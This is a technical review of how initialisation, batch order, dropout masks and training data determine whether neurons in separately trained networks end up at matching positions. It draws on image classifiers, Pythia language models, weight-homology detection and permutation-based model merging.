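With new starting weights, every layer differs by about as much as under a random re-ordering at both rates. The effect of a new batch order is smaller at the lower rate, falling from 48% to 11% of that baseline in the first layer and from 85% to 28% in the third. By the formula used earlier, the weights of same-index neurons in the third layer would correlate at about 0.28 at the higher rate and 0.92 at the lower one.

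Shorter training does not explain this. The low-rate runs could have ended sooner, because a rate that starts at 0.001 has to halve only seven times before training stops, instead of ten. But with a patience of ten epochs, seven halvings still take at least 70 epochs, and the first-layer distance rose only from 1.02 to 1.24.

The first-layer weights also moved well away from their starting values. With PyTorch's default settings, these weights would begin with a total size of about 2.6. At the lower rate they ended at about 6.6, measured around their mean, so training must have moved them by at least 4. Two runs with different batch orders finished only 1.02 apart, so most of the movement was common to both. Training produced this shared movement, though some of it may have amplified patterns already present in the random weights. In the third layer, the same calculation gives a minimum movement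 of about 2, which is less than the final gap of 5.97, so it cannot show whether most of the movement there was shared.

These networks trained on all 50,000 images, which is why the distance of 8.01 is so much larger than the 3.42 in the main experiment, which used 12,500. With 25,000 images, the distance was 5.62. As a percentage of the baseline for each training-set size, the first-layer distance produced by a new batch order was 29% with 12,500 images, 40% with 25,000 and 48% with 50,000. A larger set means more updates in each epoch and so more chances for two runs to separate, though it also changes what the network learns. The good agreement in the main experiment therefore depends on its small training set as well as on the shared initialisation.

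### Language models with the wrong label

Few groups can afford to train a language model repeatedly, so many comparisons depend on models that others have released. PolyPythias, which van der Wal and colleagues published in 2025, is a collection of fifty training runs based on the Pythia language models. Its "data-seed" models share the same starting weights but were trained on the text in different orders. Its "weight-seed" models were meant to have different starting weights but the same text order.

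In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, a study of how preferences pass from one model to another, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that the released weight-seed models did not use different initialisation seeds. They therefore trained two new 160-million-parameter models with different starting weights, following the original set-up as closely as they could. They also retrained the standard Pythia model of that size so that all three came from the same computing environment.

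Any study that used the released weight-seed models to measure the effect of initialisation measured something else. If the order of the text was also the same, as the label implies, the models are repeats of a single run and differ only because of rounding or other details of the computing environment. Neurons would then keep their positions far better than after a real change of starting weights, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that initialisation hardly matters in language models. The earlier finding that patterns of training-data influence are highly consistent across starting weights would need rechecking if it relied on these models. Comparisons between data-seed models do not have this problem.

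Comparing the finished models might not have revealed the mistake. In small image networks, changing one weight is enough to make two runs disagree about as often as unrelated runs do, so repeats of a language-model run could also look like separate models. A more reliable check is to compare the weights saved before the first training step, which are identical at every index if the runs share an initialisation.

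## Dropout masks

With a dropout rate of p = 0.2, an activation of 1 becomes 0 in a fifth of training steps and 1.25 in the rest, so its average is still 1. After training, all neurons stay on, without rescaling.

Changing the seed for the dropout masks might move neurons to different positions. Testing whether dropout itself makes the neurons of two networks easier to match requires a different comparison, between networks trained with dropout and networks trained without it.

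### Two mask sequences

Take two hidden neurons that both have activation 1 and an outgoing weight of 0. The target output is 1, the loss is half the squared error, the learning rate is 0.1 and p is 0.5, so dropout doubles the activations it keeps. The output is 0 under every mask. In the first step, the outgoing weight of a kept neuron therefore grows by 0.1 × 1 × 2 = 0.2, while that of a dropped neuron stays at 0:

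| Neurons kept | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Only the first | 0.2 | 0 |
| Only the second | 0 | 0.2 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

The four masks are equally likely, so each weight grows by 0.1 on average, as it would without dropout. But suppose run A keeps only the first neuron in this step and run B keeps only the second. If both runs keep both neurons in the next step, each has an output of 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 and an error of 0.6, so both weights grow by 0.12. Run A ends with weights of 0.32 and 0.12, and run B ends with 0.12 and 0.32.

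A dropped neuron's incoming weights don't change, because the error signal reaches them through the neuron's output. Each example in a batch gets its own mask. Cretu and colleagues used batches of 64 images and 20% dropout, so each neuron in the 500-neuron layer learned from about 51 of the images in a batch, and the selection differed from neuron to neuron.

### Why new masks and a new batch order have similar effects

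Both changes alter which images contribute to a neuron's update at a given step, and neither changes the update on average. By a rough estimate, the noise from the masks at 20% dropout has about half the standard deviation of the noise from the batches. If an image's gradient for some weight is g, dropout at rate p turns it into 0 or g/(1 − p), which has a variance of g² · p/(1 − p), or 0.25g² at 20% dropout. Drawing the images at random produces a variance of about g² per image, provided that the gradients of different images mostly cancel out. This estimate leaves out that the masks also change the network's output and therefore its error.

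The resulting distances between networks differ less than this calculation might suggest. Cretu and colleagues trained their image network on CIFAR-10 training sets of three sizes and on CIFAR-100. New masks gave a smaller weight distance than a new batch order in 14 of the 16 layer comparisons, but usually by very little. With 25,000 CIFAR-10 images, for example, the third-layer distance was 28.64 with new masks and 28.66 with a new batch order. The largest relative gap was in the first layer with 50,000 images (6.54 against 8.01), but the results there varied considerably between copies.

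The distances may be similar because training amplifies small differences so strongly that their initial size hardly matters, as in the experiments with a single altered weight. Hardware noise may also contribute to both distances. Their similarity therefore doesn't show that masks and batches disturb training equally.

Neither source of noise favours any one neuron for long. With 12,500 training images, 20% dropout removes each neuron for about 2,500 images per epoch, give or take 45. But the starting weights differ between neurons, and new masks did not overturn the order those weights set.

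### Where Cretu and colleagues applied dropout

The original image network in *Stolen Memories* also had 25% dropout after each of its two pooling layers. Cretu and colleagues mention only the lower rate after the 500-neuron layer, so they may have removed the pooling-layer dropout or left it at 25%.

If they removed it, the masks could affect the filters only through the error signals passed back from the 500-neuron layer. The first-layer result would then be more striking, because masks two layers higher would have separated the filters of two runs about as far as a new batch order did.

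It is unclear from the paper whether the Purchase100 network used dropout. The network's description doesn't mention it, but one version of the paper attributes the attack results on Purchase100 partly to the model being "regularised with dropout".

If the network had no dropout, the distances for new dropout masks measure only hardware noise or other uncontrolled differences. Squared distance is the natural scale for adding independent sources of noise, and on that scale 89% of the first-layer effect attributed to batch order would be present without any change of seed. The Purchase100 results would then be poor evidence about batch order or dropout, though new starting weights would still give the largest distance.

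### Does dropout make networks more alike?

Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, compared nine-layer convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 at nine dropout rates from 0 to 0.8. They trained ten networks at each rate, each from different starting weights.

To compare two copies, they showed both the same 1,000 test images. For each copy, they calculated how differently a layer responded to every pair of images, which gave 499,500 distances. They then correlated the two lists of distances and squared the correlation. This score, which they call representational consistency, is 100% if both copies treat the same pairs of images as similar and the same pairs as different.

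In the last convolutional layer, consistency rose from 44% without dropout to 64.7% at a rate of 0.6, then fell at higher rates. Keeping dropout on during testing and averaging the distances over ten masks raised the maximum slightly, to 67.8%. Moderate dropout also improved accuracy on the test images.

Mehrer and colleagues attribute part of the gain to tighter clustering by class. Even without dropout, the average responses to the ten classes were arranged similarly in different networks, with a consistency of 88%. The networks differed mostly in how they arranged individual images within a class. Dropout pulled the images of each class closer together, so the distances between images depended more on the arrangement of the classes. At a dropout rate of 0.8, the consistency of the class arrangement fell to 74%.

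The score can therefore rise even if the networks represent individual images no more similarly. Suppose the variation in each network's distances has a part common to both networks and a part specific to that network, and the specific parts are uncorrelated. If the common part has twice the variance of the specific part, the correlation is 2/3 and the consistency is 44%. Doubling the common variance raises the correlation to 4/5 and the consistency to 64%, close to the observed increase, although the specific parts are still uncorrelated.

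The consistency score is also of limited use for matching neurons, because shuffling a layer's neurons leaves the distances between its responses unchanged. Two networks can therefore score highly when their neurons are in different positions, and even when no neuron has an exact partner. For example, if one network's neurons represent a and b and the other's represent (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, the Euclidean distances between responses to different images are the same in both networks. But if a and b are independent and have equal variance, the best one-to-one matching has an average absolute correlation of only 0.71.

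The choice of layer is also a problem. The last convolutional layer has ten feature maps, one for each class, so the labels already fix their order. An increase in consistency there is weak evidence about hidden layers with hundreds of interchangeable neurons.

In theory, dropout could help or hinder one-to-one matching. With a squared-error loss and a linear output, the average loss over all masks is

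(ŷ − t)² + p/(1 − p) · Σᵢ cᵢ²,

where ŷ is the output without dropout, t is the target and cᵢ is neuron i's contribution to the output. At 20% dropout, one neuron contributing 3 adds a penalty of 2.25, while three neurons contributing 1 each add only 0.75. Dropout therefore encourages a network to spread a contribution over several neurons.

If those neurons learn similar features, each is more likely to have a good match in another network. But if the two networks contain different numbers of copies, one-to-one matching leaves some copies without a good match. Like weight decay, the penalty does not depend on the order of the neurons. Testing whether dropout helps or hinders matching overall would require matching hidden neurons in networks trained with and without it, which Mehrer and colleagues did not do.

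Switching off units can give each unit's position a fixed meaning if the choice of units depends on the data. *Mapping model units to visual neurons reveals population code for social behaviour* (2024) uses this idea, called knockout training, in a model of fruit-fly behaviour. When the model trains on data from flies with one type of visual neuron silenced, the corresponding model unit is switched off. This encourages every run to place that cell type's function at the same index. Ordinary dropout, the study's comparison method, chooses its masks at random, so it does not link units to cell types.

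### Masks that separate identical neurons

In one special case, the masks determine the order of the neurons. The two neurons in the example at the start of this section were identical before training, and only the masks made them different, so swapping the masks swapped the final weights.

Blumenfeld, Gilboa and Soudry (2019), in *Is Feature Diversity Necessary in Neural Network Initialization?*, tested whether a deep network could learn when all features within each layer started out identical. They set almost all the weights of a residual network to zero and gave the remaining weights in each layer a single common value. With 1% dropout, the network reached 95.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Without dropout and with deterministic arithmetic, it stayed at 10%, the level of chance. Randomly initialising only the few layers that widen the network gave 95.0% without dropout.

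Blumenfeld, Gilboa and Soudry (2020), in *Beyond Signal Propagation*, repeated the experiment with a revised design and longer training:

| Starting weights | Source of noise | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Standard training | 95.40% |
| Identical features | 1% dropout | 95.46% |
| Identical features | GPU arithmetic only | 95.37% |
| Identical features | None | 24.79% |

The result without noise was above chance this time, perhaps because even a single feature can carry some information about the class, but it was still far below the others.

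GPU rounding errors alone were therefore enough for training to succeed. This makes the dropout result harder to interpret, because only the failed run is labelled "deterministic", so the network with dropout may also have had GPU noise. There is some evidence that dropout itself helped. On some hardware, networks that relied on rounding errors stayed at 10% accuracy for an unpredictable number of epochs before they began to learn, and adding dropout prevented this delay.

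Noise can separate identical features only if the differences it creates persist through the network. Blumenfeld and colleagues demonstrated this with a second architecture, in which they could make a layer start out averaging all its inputs. Such a layer erases the difference between features of 1.2 and 0.8 by turning both into 1.0. They varied thirteen layers, and accuracy was 94.05% when none of them averaged, 87.85% when five did and 29.77% when all thirteen did.

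These experiments measured accuracy, not neuron positions, but the effect on positions follows from the symmetry. If all neurons in a layer start identical and only dropout separates them, swapping two neurons' masks throughout training must swap their final roles. A new mask seed would then reorder the neurons much as new starting weights normally do. If rounding errors separate the neurons instead, even two runs with identical seeds could end up with different orders.

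Ordinary random initialisation avoids this situation, and very little randomness may be enough. In a smaller experiment on handwritten digits, Blumenfeld and colleagues started groups of hidden neurons with the same incoming weights, which lowered accuracy. Mixing in 1% of independent random weights eliminated the loss in accuracy.

### Dropout in language models

Language models differ in whether they use dropout during pre-training, the long first phase in which they learn from general text. Google's BERT (2018) used a rate of 10%, while the company's much larger PaLM (2022) used none. Dropout is less useful when a model sees most of its text only once, because the model is then less likely to overfit. Developers of the leading models of 2026 generally don't publish this setting, so it is uncertain how many of those models use dropout.

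In a model pre-trained without dropout, differences between runs must come from the starting weights, the data and its order, or the hardware. Dropout can still be used in fine-tuning, as it was for PaLM, but copies of the same model start fine-tuning with the same trained weights, so their neurons already have distinct functions before dropout masks any of them.

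## Overlapping, disjoint and different training data

Two networks that start from the same weights can keep most of their early neurons in the same positions even if they share no training images. In Cretu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, the first-layer correlation was 0.71 with disjoint training sets, compared with 0.74 with a new batch order.

### Why different samples give similar gradients

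Suppose a weight's gradient varies between images with standard deviation σ. Its average over a random sample of n images typically differs from the average over all possible images by σ/√n, so two disjoint samples of that size have averages that differ by about σ√(2/n). For samples of 12,500 images, the difference is 0.013σ. For batches of 64 images, it is about 0.18σ, or 14 times as much, even if both batches come from the same training set.

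If neuron 17 has the same weights in both networks, its average gradient is nearly the same in each, so both copies move in nearly the same direction. If the starting weights differ, the copies move in different directions even when the networks train on identical images.

The small gap between two training sets, 0.013σ, does add up, however, because it has the same sign in every pass. When two runs use the same images in different orders, their batch gradients have nearly the same total by the end of each pass, so most of the differences cancel. This would explain why new data separates networks somewhat further than a new order. Sharing a quarter of the images multiplies the gap by √0.75, a reduction of only 13%.

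The argument holds for weights that do not yet depend on the sample, so it applies best to early training. Cretu and colleagues trained the same design on 14,000 images for their attack experiments, and it correctly classified 99.9% of its training images but only 67.5% of new ones. By that stage, a network's own images produce hardly any gradient, while another network's images would still produce a large one. But early agreement may be enough to fix the positions if they settle as early as in Sharma and colleagues' networks.

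### Averaging two digit classifiers

An early demonstration came from federated learning, in which phones train copies of a model on their users' data and a server averages the resulting weights. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) point out in *Federated Learning of Deep Networks using Model Averaging* that if the examples are divided among the phones at random, the expected loss on each phone's data equals the loss on all the data. This makes averaging plausible but doesn't guarantee that it works for neural networks, so they tested it on two networks.

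McMahan and colleagues trained two networks, each with two hidden layers of 200 neurons, on non-overlapping random samples of 600 handwritten digits from MNIST. They trained each network for 240 updates, roughly the point at which it began to overfit, then blended the two sets of weights in 50 different proportions and measured the loss on the full MNIST training set.

The paper reports the losses as curves rather than numbers. When the two networks started from different weights, averaging them produced a bad model, and the plot's vertical axis runs from 0.4 to 1.2. When they started from the same weights, the average had a clearly lower loss than either original network, and the axis runs only from 0.40 to 0.54.

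The average of two networks can outperform both if each has learned what is common to all digits plus quirks of its own 600 examples. Averaging keeps the common part and partly cancels the quirks, but only if the neurons being averaged have similar functions. The shared initialisation evidently kept those functions similar, although 240 updates is a short run compared with the 10,000 or more in Cretu and colleagues' experiments.

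The published version of the study also has a harder test, in which most of 100 simulated phones held images of only two digits. In one setting, a convolutional network still reached 99% accuracy, but it needed 229 rounds of training and averaging, compared with 20 when the images were split randomly. However, the copies started every round from the same averaged weights, so they had little time to diverge. Two networks trained to the end on different digits might not average nearly as well.

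### New data against new starting weights

If initialisation mainly decides where a feature ends up, it should matter much less for a measure that ignores position. Liang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Knowledge Consistency Between Neural Networks and Beyond*, used such a measure. They trained a small extra network to predict one network's activations in a layer from the other's activations in the same layer. Their instability score is

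Var(x − x̂)/Var(x),

where x is the real activation and x̂ the prediction. A score of 0 means that the prediction is perfect, and a score of 1 means that it explains none of the variation.

The predictor can read from any neuron, so moving a feature from index 17 to index 203 doesn't change the score. It can also combine neurons, so the earlier example, where one network has neurons for a and b and the other has neurons for a + b and a + 2b, would get a perfect score of 0. The predictor also has a few nonlinear steps, with a penalty that favours a linear answer when one is sufficient.

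Liang and colleagues trained image classifiers on photographs of 200 bird species. In one comparison the networks had different starting weights and the same images. In the other, each of two networks trained on a different random half of the images:

| Layer | New starting weights | Different images |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, fourth convolutional | 0.086 | 0.089 |
| AlexNet, fifth convolutional | 0.116 | 0.155 |
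| VGG-16, tenth convolutional | 0.124 | 0.121 |
| VGG-16, last convolutional | 0.196 | 0.198 |
| ResNet-34, last convolutional | 0.776 | 0.275 |

In AlexNet and VGG-16, new starting weights and new images changed the available features by similar amounts. This fits Cretu and colleagues' results, where new starting weights scrambled the positions but had no comparable effect on the outputs. Most of the agreement was also linear. In AlexNet's fourth layer, the linear part of the predictor accounted for about 82% of the variance between networks with different starting weights, and the nonlinear parts for another 10%.

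ResNet-34 is the exception, and the reason is unclear. Liang and colleagues suggest that deep networks overfit when the training set is small, so different starts lead to different features. In a related experiment on the same birds, their ResNet-34 networks classified only about 31% of images correctly, so the networks may just have been poor. But overfitting should also have made the score high when the networks were trained on different images, since each then had only half as many to learn from.

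The two columns are not a clean comparison because the networks in the second had smaller training sets, and there was only one pair per architecture. It is also unclear from the description whether the networks in each pair shared their starting weights. If they did not, the second column measures the combined effect of different data and different starting weights.

### Two seeds and two collections of text

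Zhang and Goldstein (2026), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, separated the effects of initialisation and training data in language models. They wanted to detect whether one model's weights derive from another's, for instance when a company copies a model and continues training it. They count two models that share only their random starting weights as related, so they needed to check that similar training text alone would not make models appear related.

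They trained four models of 291 million parameters each, combining two seeds with two collections of text. One collection was 12 billion tokens (words or word fragments) of general web pages and the other 4.6 billion tokens of mathematical web pages. They then compared the models' embedding tables, which have one row per token and one column per coordinate of the residual stream. The method works in three steps:

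1. Find the rotation (possibly with a reflection) that brings one embedding table closest to the other.
2. Use the Hungarian algorithm to find the re-ordering of coordinates that most resembles this rotation, and add up the rotation's entries at the matched positions. Call the total c.
3. Bound the probability of such a total arising by chance, using p ≤ n! · exp(−c²/2), where n is the number of coordinates.

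The factor n! corrects for searching every possible order. When the tables are identical, c equals n. For a model with 896 coordinates, the bound falls below 1 only when c exceeds about 102.

Models with the same seed showed a clear diagonal line in the resulting matrix, even when one had trained on general text and the other on mathematics. Coordinate 17 in one model, for example, still corresponded to coordinate 17 in the other. Models with different seeds showed no such line and no significant match however their coordinates were reordered, even when trained on the same text. But their attention layers shared some block-shaped patterns, which Zhang and Goldstein take as a sign that the same text may lead to similar attention features.

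Zhang and Goldstein explain the lasting trace by symmetry. Suppose the loss depends on two weights, u and v, only through u² + v², and they start at 3 and 4. The gradient then points along (3, 4), so an update multiplies both weights by the same factor and their ratio stays at 3:4. Different data can change that factor but not the ratio. Real training only approximates this, partly because the Adam optimiser rescales each weight's update separately.

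The diagonal could also arise, whatever the models had learned, because tokens that are rare in one of the collections may keep much of their random starting values. Another of Zhang and Goldstein's experiments avoids this problem. They replaced the embedding table of a trained model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with zeros and continued training with a different tokenizer. After 1.6 billion tokens, 110 of the 896 coordinates matched their original index, and after 4.8 billion all of them did. The new table had no starting values to retain, so the model's other weights must have determined its order.

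These results concern coordinates of the residual stream, so they don't directly show that neurons in the feed-forward layers stay in place. The models trained from different seeds may still have something in common despite the negative result, because the test can only detect a re-ordering and would miss a similarity between models whose residual streams differ by some other rotation.

### Larger training sets

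Cretu and colleagues trained networks on 12,500, 25,000 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and found no sign that more data leads networks with different starting weights to the same neuron order. The distance between these networks' weights stayed within 5% of the random-permutation baseline in every hidden layer at every training-set size. Networks with the same starting weights but different batch orders ended further apart as the training set grew.

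These figures don't test the sampling argument, because each copy trained on the same images as its target. Testing it would require pairs of disjoint training sets of several sizes, and CIFAR-10 has only enough training images for two disjoint sets of 25,000.

Cretu and colleagues trained networks on different amounts of data, using the same seeds, and compared them by eye. The first-layer activation maps changed gradually as the training set grew, then stabilised, and remained broadly aligned throughout. The researchers attribute the stabilisation to less overfitting and more robust features.

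### Faces of different ages

Random samples from one collection differ only by chance. To see whether a systematic difference would matter, Cretu and colleagues trained their image network to recognise smiles in CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces. The target network saw 20,000 faces, all "older" in the sense that they lacked the dataset's "young" label. The comparison networks trained on other faces, either all older or with the collection's natural mix, in which 22.6% are older. These are the weight distances from the target:

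| Training faces and seeds | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron order only (random-permutation baseline) | 6.93 | 9.55 | 19.09 |
| All older, new seeds | 6.89 | 10.09 | 19.19 |
| Mixed ages, new seeds | 6.88 | 9.58 | 19.07 |
| All older, same seeds | 2.87 | 7.26 | 4.86 |
| Mixed ages, same seeds | 2.96 | 6.90 | 4.51 |

Cretu and colleagues first point to the rows with new seeds, where the age mix makes little difference. But those networks are already about as far from the target as a random shuffle, so a different age mix could hardly have increased the distance. An effect could show up only in the rows with the same seeds.

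There, the mixed-age networks were no further from the target overall. They were 0.09 further away in the first layer, within the reported spread of 0.15, and slightly closer in the other two. The differences are hard to interpret because only one comparison network was trained entirely on older faces, against five trained on mixed ages. CelebA has 45,865 older faces, too few for a third separate set of 20,000.

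The third layer's small distances are also less informative than they seem. With PyTorch's default settings, the layer's weights would start with a total size of about 12.9, and they ended at about 13.5. If training only added unrelated changes to the same starting weights, the final weights of two networks would still correlate at about 0.91. By the formula used earlier, the measured distances imply a correlation of about 0.94, so nearly all of the agreement could come from the shared starting weights. In the second layer, the shared starting weights alone would give a correlation of 0.36, and the distances imply 0.42 to 0.48. The gap is large only in the first layer, where the corresponding figures are 0.27 and about 0.82. The best evidence that a different age mix leaves learned features in place therefore comes from the first layer, which has only 20 filters.

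### When the task changes

All the face networks had the same task, and a small network probably detects a smile in much the same way whatever the person's age. When two networks have different tasks, a neuron in one may have no counterpart in the other. Cretu and colleagues therefore define alignment only for networks with the same task. If one network classifies animals and another vehicles, they argue, the two probably learn different features, so it makes no sense to ask whether those features are in the right order.

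Liang and colleagues illustrate this with two VGG-16 networks trained on the same photographs. One was trained to identify 320 species of birds and dogs, the other only to tell birds from dogs. The species network's activations could reconstruct more of the other network's features than the reverse. Their evidence is pictures of activation maps rather than scores, but the direction is what one would expect, because a filter that helps to separate two kinds of sparrow is of little use for telling a bird from a dog. The simpler network may therefore never develop such a filter, even at the same index and from the same starting weights.

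## What stays unmatched after the best re-ordering

Two networks trained for the same task from different starting weights agree no better than chance when their neurons are compared position by position. Re-ordering the neurons of one network removes the mismatch due only to position. If a neuron still has no good partner, the other network may have no equivalent or may spread the same function over several neurons, or the matching algorithm may have failed to find the counterpart.

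### How much re-ordering recovers

Cretu and colleagues re-ordered the neurons of small image networks that differed from the target in every random choice and in their training images. The table gives the weight distance from the target and the mean correlation of same-index neurons. For comparison, the bottom row shows networks that shared the target's starting weights but differed in everything else, and were not re-ordered.

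| Re-ordering | Distance, first layer | Distance, second | Distance, third | Correlation, first layer | Correlation, second | Correlation, third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.44 | 16.56 | 30.98 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Sorting by summed weights | 11.51 | 16.28 | 30.96 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Weights, bottom-up | 8.87 | 14.19 | 29.35 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Weights, top-down | 10.80 | 14.98 | 30.37 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
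| Activation distance | 9.45 | 14.51 | 30.13 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Activation correlation | 9.38 | 14.58 | 30.45 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| None, shared starting weights | 5.17 | 11.46 | 24.92 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.18 |

Sorting, the crudest method, orders the neurons in each network by the sum of their incoming weights, without comparing the networks. Very different filters can have the same sum, so its poor results are unsurprising.

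In the first two layers, the best re-ordering closes about three quarters of the gap between the top and bottom rows' correlations. By that measure, most of the mismatch there was only a difference in the neurons' positions. One entry in the second layer looks wrong. Matching by correlation should produce a higher mean correlation than any other method, but it scores 0.29 there, against 0.39 for matching by activation distance. This may be a misprint, or the matching and scoring may have used different pixels.

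The results for the 500-neuron third layer are harder to interpret. Its weight distance falls only from 30.98 to 29.35 at best, while its correlation rises from 0.01 to 0.20. Cretu and colleagues attribute the small change in distance to the layer's size and to matching errors in the other layers. Each third-layer neuron has 25 weights for every second-layer filter, so one mismatched filter misaligns 25 weights in every third-layer neuron.

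Weight distance is also a poor guide to what these neurons do. Networks that shared their starting weights were much closer together in this layer (distance 24.92) than the re-ordered ones, but had slightly lower correlation. Much of their closeness may come from random starting values that training did not change.

Chance may explain part of both numbers. By a rough estimate, the best one-to-one pairing of 500 unrelated neurons with 1,251 random weights each would cut the squared distance by about 8%, compared with the 10% cut the best method achieved. If the 500 images used for matching were also used for scoring, which is unclear, chance alone could produce a mean correlation of about 0.13. The correlation of 0.12 from bottom-up weight matching is safer evidence because that method never uses the activations. So the third layer does contain real counterparts at other positions, but most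 of its neurons still have no close partner.

On CIFAR-100 the results were similar: the best re-ordering reduced the distance from 12.90 to 8.46 in the first layer and only from 36.78 to 34.70 in the third. The fully connected Purchase100 network behaved differently:

| Purchase100 networks | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| New starting weights, no re-ordering | 56.67 | 36.37 | 17.81 |
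| New starting weights, best re-ordering | 47.26 | 28.49 | 14.33 |
| Shared starting weights, no re-ordering | 49.17 | 31.70 | 13.67 |

Here, re-ordering after training brought the weights about as close as sharing the starting weights did. But matching by correlation almost failed in the second and third layers of this network, where it left distances of 36.09 and 17.58. Someone who tried only that method would have wrongly concluded that the two networks had little in common.

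### Splitting, merging and shared subspaces

Even a perfect matching algorithm would leave some neurons without a partner, because two networks can split the same feature across different numbers of neurons. Suppose network A has one neuron with activation 1 for any curve, while network B has one neuron for left-hand curves and another for right-hand curves. If the two kinds of curve never appear in the same image, the activation of A's neuron is exactly the sum of B's two. B's next layer can then receive the same input as A's by giving both neurons the weight that A's next layer gives its one.

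The correlation between A's neuron and either of B's is only 0.67, however. If B divided curves into k kinds, each in a fraction q of the images, it would be

√((1 − kq)/(k(1 − q))),

which gives 0.41 for four kinds. One-to-one matching pairs A's neuron with one of the parts and assigns the rest to whatever is left over.

When one neuron in A is split into two in B, B's neurons determine A's, but A's doesn't determine B's because it doesn't indicate which way a curve bends. In the earlier example, where one network has neurons for a and b and the other has neurons for a + b and a + 2b, each pair determines the other. The two pairs span the same subspace, meaning that weighted sums of either pair can produce the same set of signals, but they use different axes.

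Shi and colleagues showed this clearly in linear autoencoders, networks that compress their input and reconstruct it without nonlinear functions. With 4,096 or more training examples, pairs of runs reliably found the same subspace under every training procedure tested. But with plain gradient descent, the distances between inputs within that subspace differed in all 48 pairs. Weight decay made the distances match, but the axes could still rotate. ReLU networks have much less of this freedom, but the example shows that networks can share a subspace without sharing neurons.

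### Filters in ImageNet classifiers

Li and colleagues looked for all of these relationships in two classifiers trained from different starting weights on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The table shows how many filters had no partner with a correlation above 0.5, even when filters could share partners. It also gives the error when a weighted sum of one network's filters predicts each filter of the other:

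| Convolutional layer | Filters | No partner above 0.5 | Lowest prediction error | Error with the heaviest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 96 | 17% | 0.162 | 0.517 |
| Second | 256 | 37% | 0.337 | 0.514 |
| Third | 384 | 63% | 0.383 | 0.496 |
| Fourth | 384 | 92% | 0.423 | 0.488 |
| Fifth | 256 | 75% | 0.436 | 0.477 |

The heaviest penalty pushes nearly all the weights in the sum to zero, so the last column is roughly the error without any prediction. Compared with that error, weighted sums removed about two thirds in the first layer but only 13% in the fourth.

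I doubt that most of the fourth layer's features are missing from the other network, even though the figure for that layer, taken at face value, means they are. In all five layers, the fit without a penalty ended with a larger error than the penalised fit on the data used for fitting. This should never happen, because the fit without a penalty can always use the same weights, so the result suggests that the fitting stopped too early. Li and colleagues also say the mapping may be suboptimal. When Liang and colleagues compared two networks of a closely related design, trained on photographs of birds, the linear part of their predictor explained about 82% of the variance in the fourth layer. Many of the unmatched filters are therefore probably spread across several filters in the other network.

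Matching whole groups of filters supports this. Li and colleagues clustered the filters of both networks together and found, for instance, four filters in one network and three in the other that responded to green objects, so a one-to-one matching must leave at least one of them unmatched. Some clusters, however, contained filters from only one network, and those are better candidates for features that the other network never learned.

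The choice of similarity measure made little difference. Seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same when correlation was replaced with mutual information, which also captures nonlinear relationships.

### A stricter test for groups

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, turned the idea of matching groups into an exact definition. A neuron's activation vector z lists its outputs over all test inputs. A group X in one network and a group Y in the other form a match with tolerance ε if every neuron x in X satisfies

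distance from z_x to the span of Y ≤ ε · |z_x|,

and every neuron in Y satisfies the same condition with respect to X. The span of Y is everything that weighted sums of its neurons can produce. With ε = 0 the match is exact, and the two groups span the same subspace.

Combining two matches gives another match, so there is a single largest one. The search for it starts with all the neurons in both layers and repeatedly deletes any that can't be rebuilt, within the tolerance, from those left in the other layer. When no more need deleting, the share of neurons left is the similarity score. Every match breaks down into "simple" matches, which are not combinations of smaller ones. If many simple matches paired one neuron with one neuron, the networks would match neuron by neuron.

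Wang and colleagues trained VGG and residual networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using five networks with different starting weights in each setting. The similarity score was very low in most convolutional layers and almost zero in those of deep networks. Layers near the input scored higher, as did some near the output, where the networks have to be similar because they produce nearly the same answers. Even in those layers, matches between small groups of neurons were very rare. They concluded that almost no single neuron or small group of neurons learned a similar representation in both networks.

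This seems to contradict the finding that 83% of first-layer filters in the ImageNet networks have a partner, mostly because the thresholds differ. If activations average zero, a correlation of 0.5 between two neurons corresponds to a relative error of √(1 − 0.5²), or 0.87. An error tolerance of 0.5 would require a correlation of 0.87, and a tolerance of 0.3 would require 0.95.

The same conversion explains how Liang and colleagues could find VGG-16 layers so predictable. In the tenth convolutional layer, they left 12.4% of the variance unexplained, which is a relative error of 0.35. A neuron with that error counts as unmatched at a tolerance of 0.3, even though the other network accounts for almost 88% of its variance.

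Deletions can also cause further deletions. In the curve example, A's neuron can't reproduce B's left-hand and right-hand neurons, so both are deleted. B then has nothing left that can reproduce A's curve neuron, so that is deleted too, even though B contained exactly the same information. The near-zero scores are good evidence against exact shared subspaces of any size, but weak evidence that the networks learned different things. Wang and colleagues leave open whether subspace matching is the right measure.

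### The case for wide networks

Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021) were much more optimistic in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*. They conjectured that most of the solutions gradient descent finds for a task have no loss barrier between them once their neurons are suitably ordered. Their search did not find such orders for trained networks, so the evidence was indirect. As they varied width, depth and dataset, the barriers between independently trained networks changed in much the same way as the barriers between randomly re-ordered copies of a single network.

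A year later, in *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth and colleagues found re-orderings that let them merge two 20-layer residual networks, trained independently on CIFAR-10, with no loss barrier, but the layers had to be 32 times the standard width. They also constructed a small example of two good solutions that no re-ordering connects without a barrier, so the result can't hold for every pair of solutions.

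Width had the same effect in Lim, Putterman and colleagues' standard residual networks, where re-ordering removed 38% of the barrier in the narrower network and 81% in the wider one.

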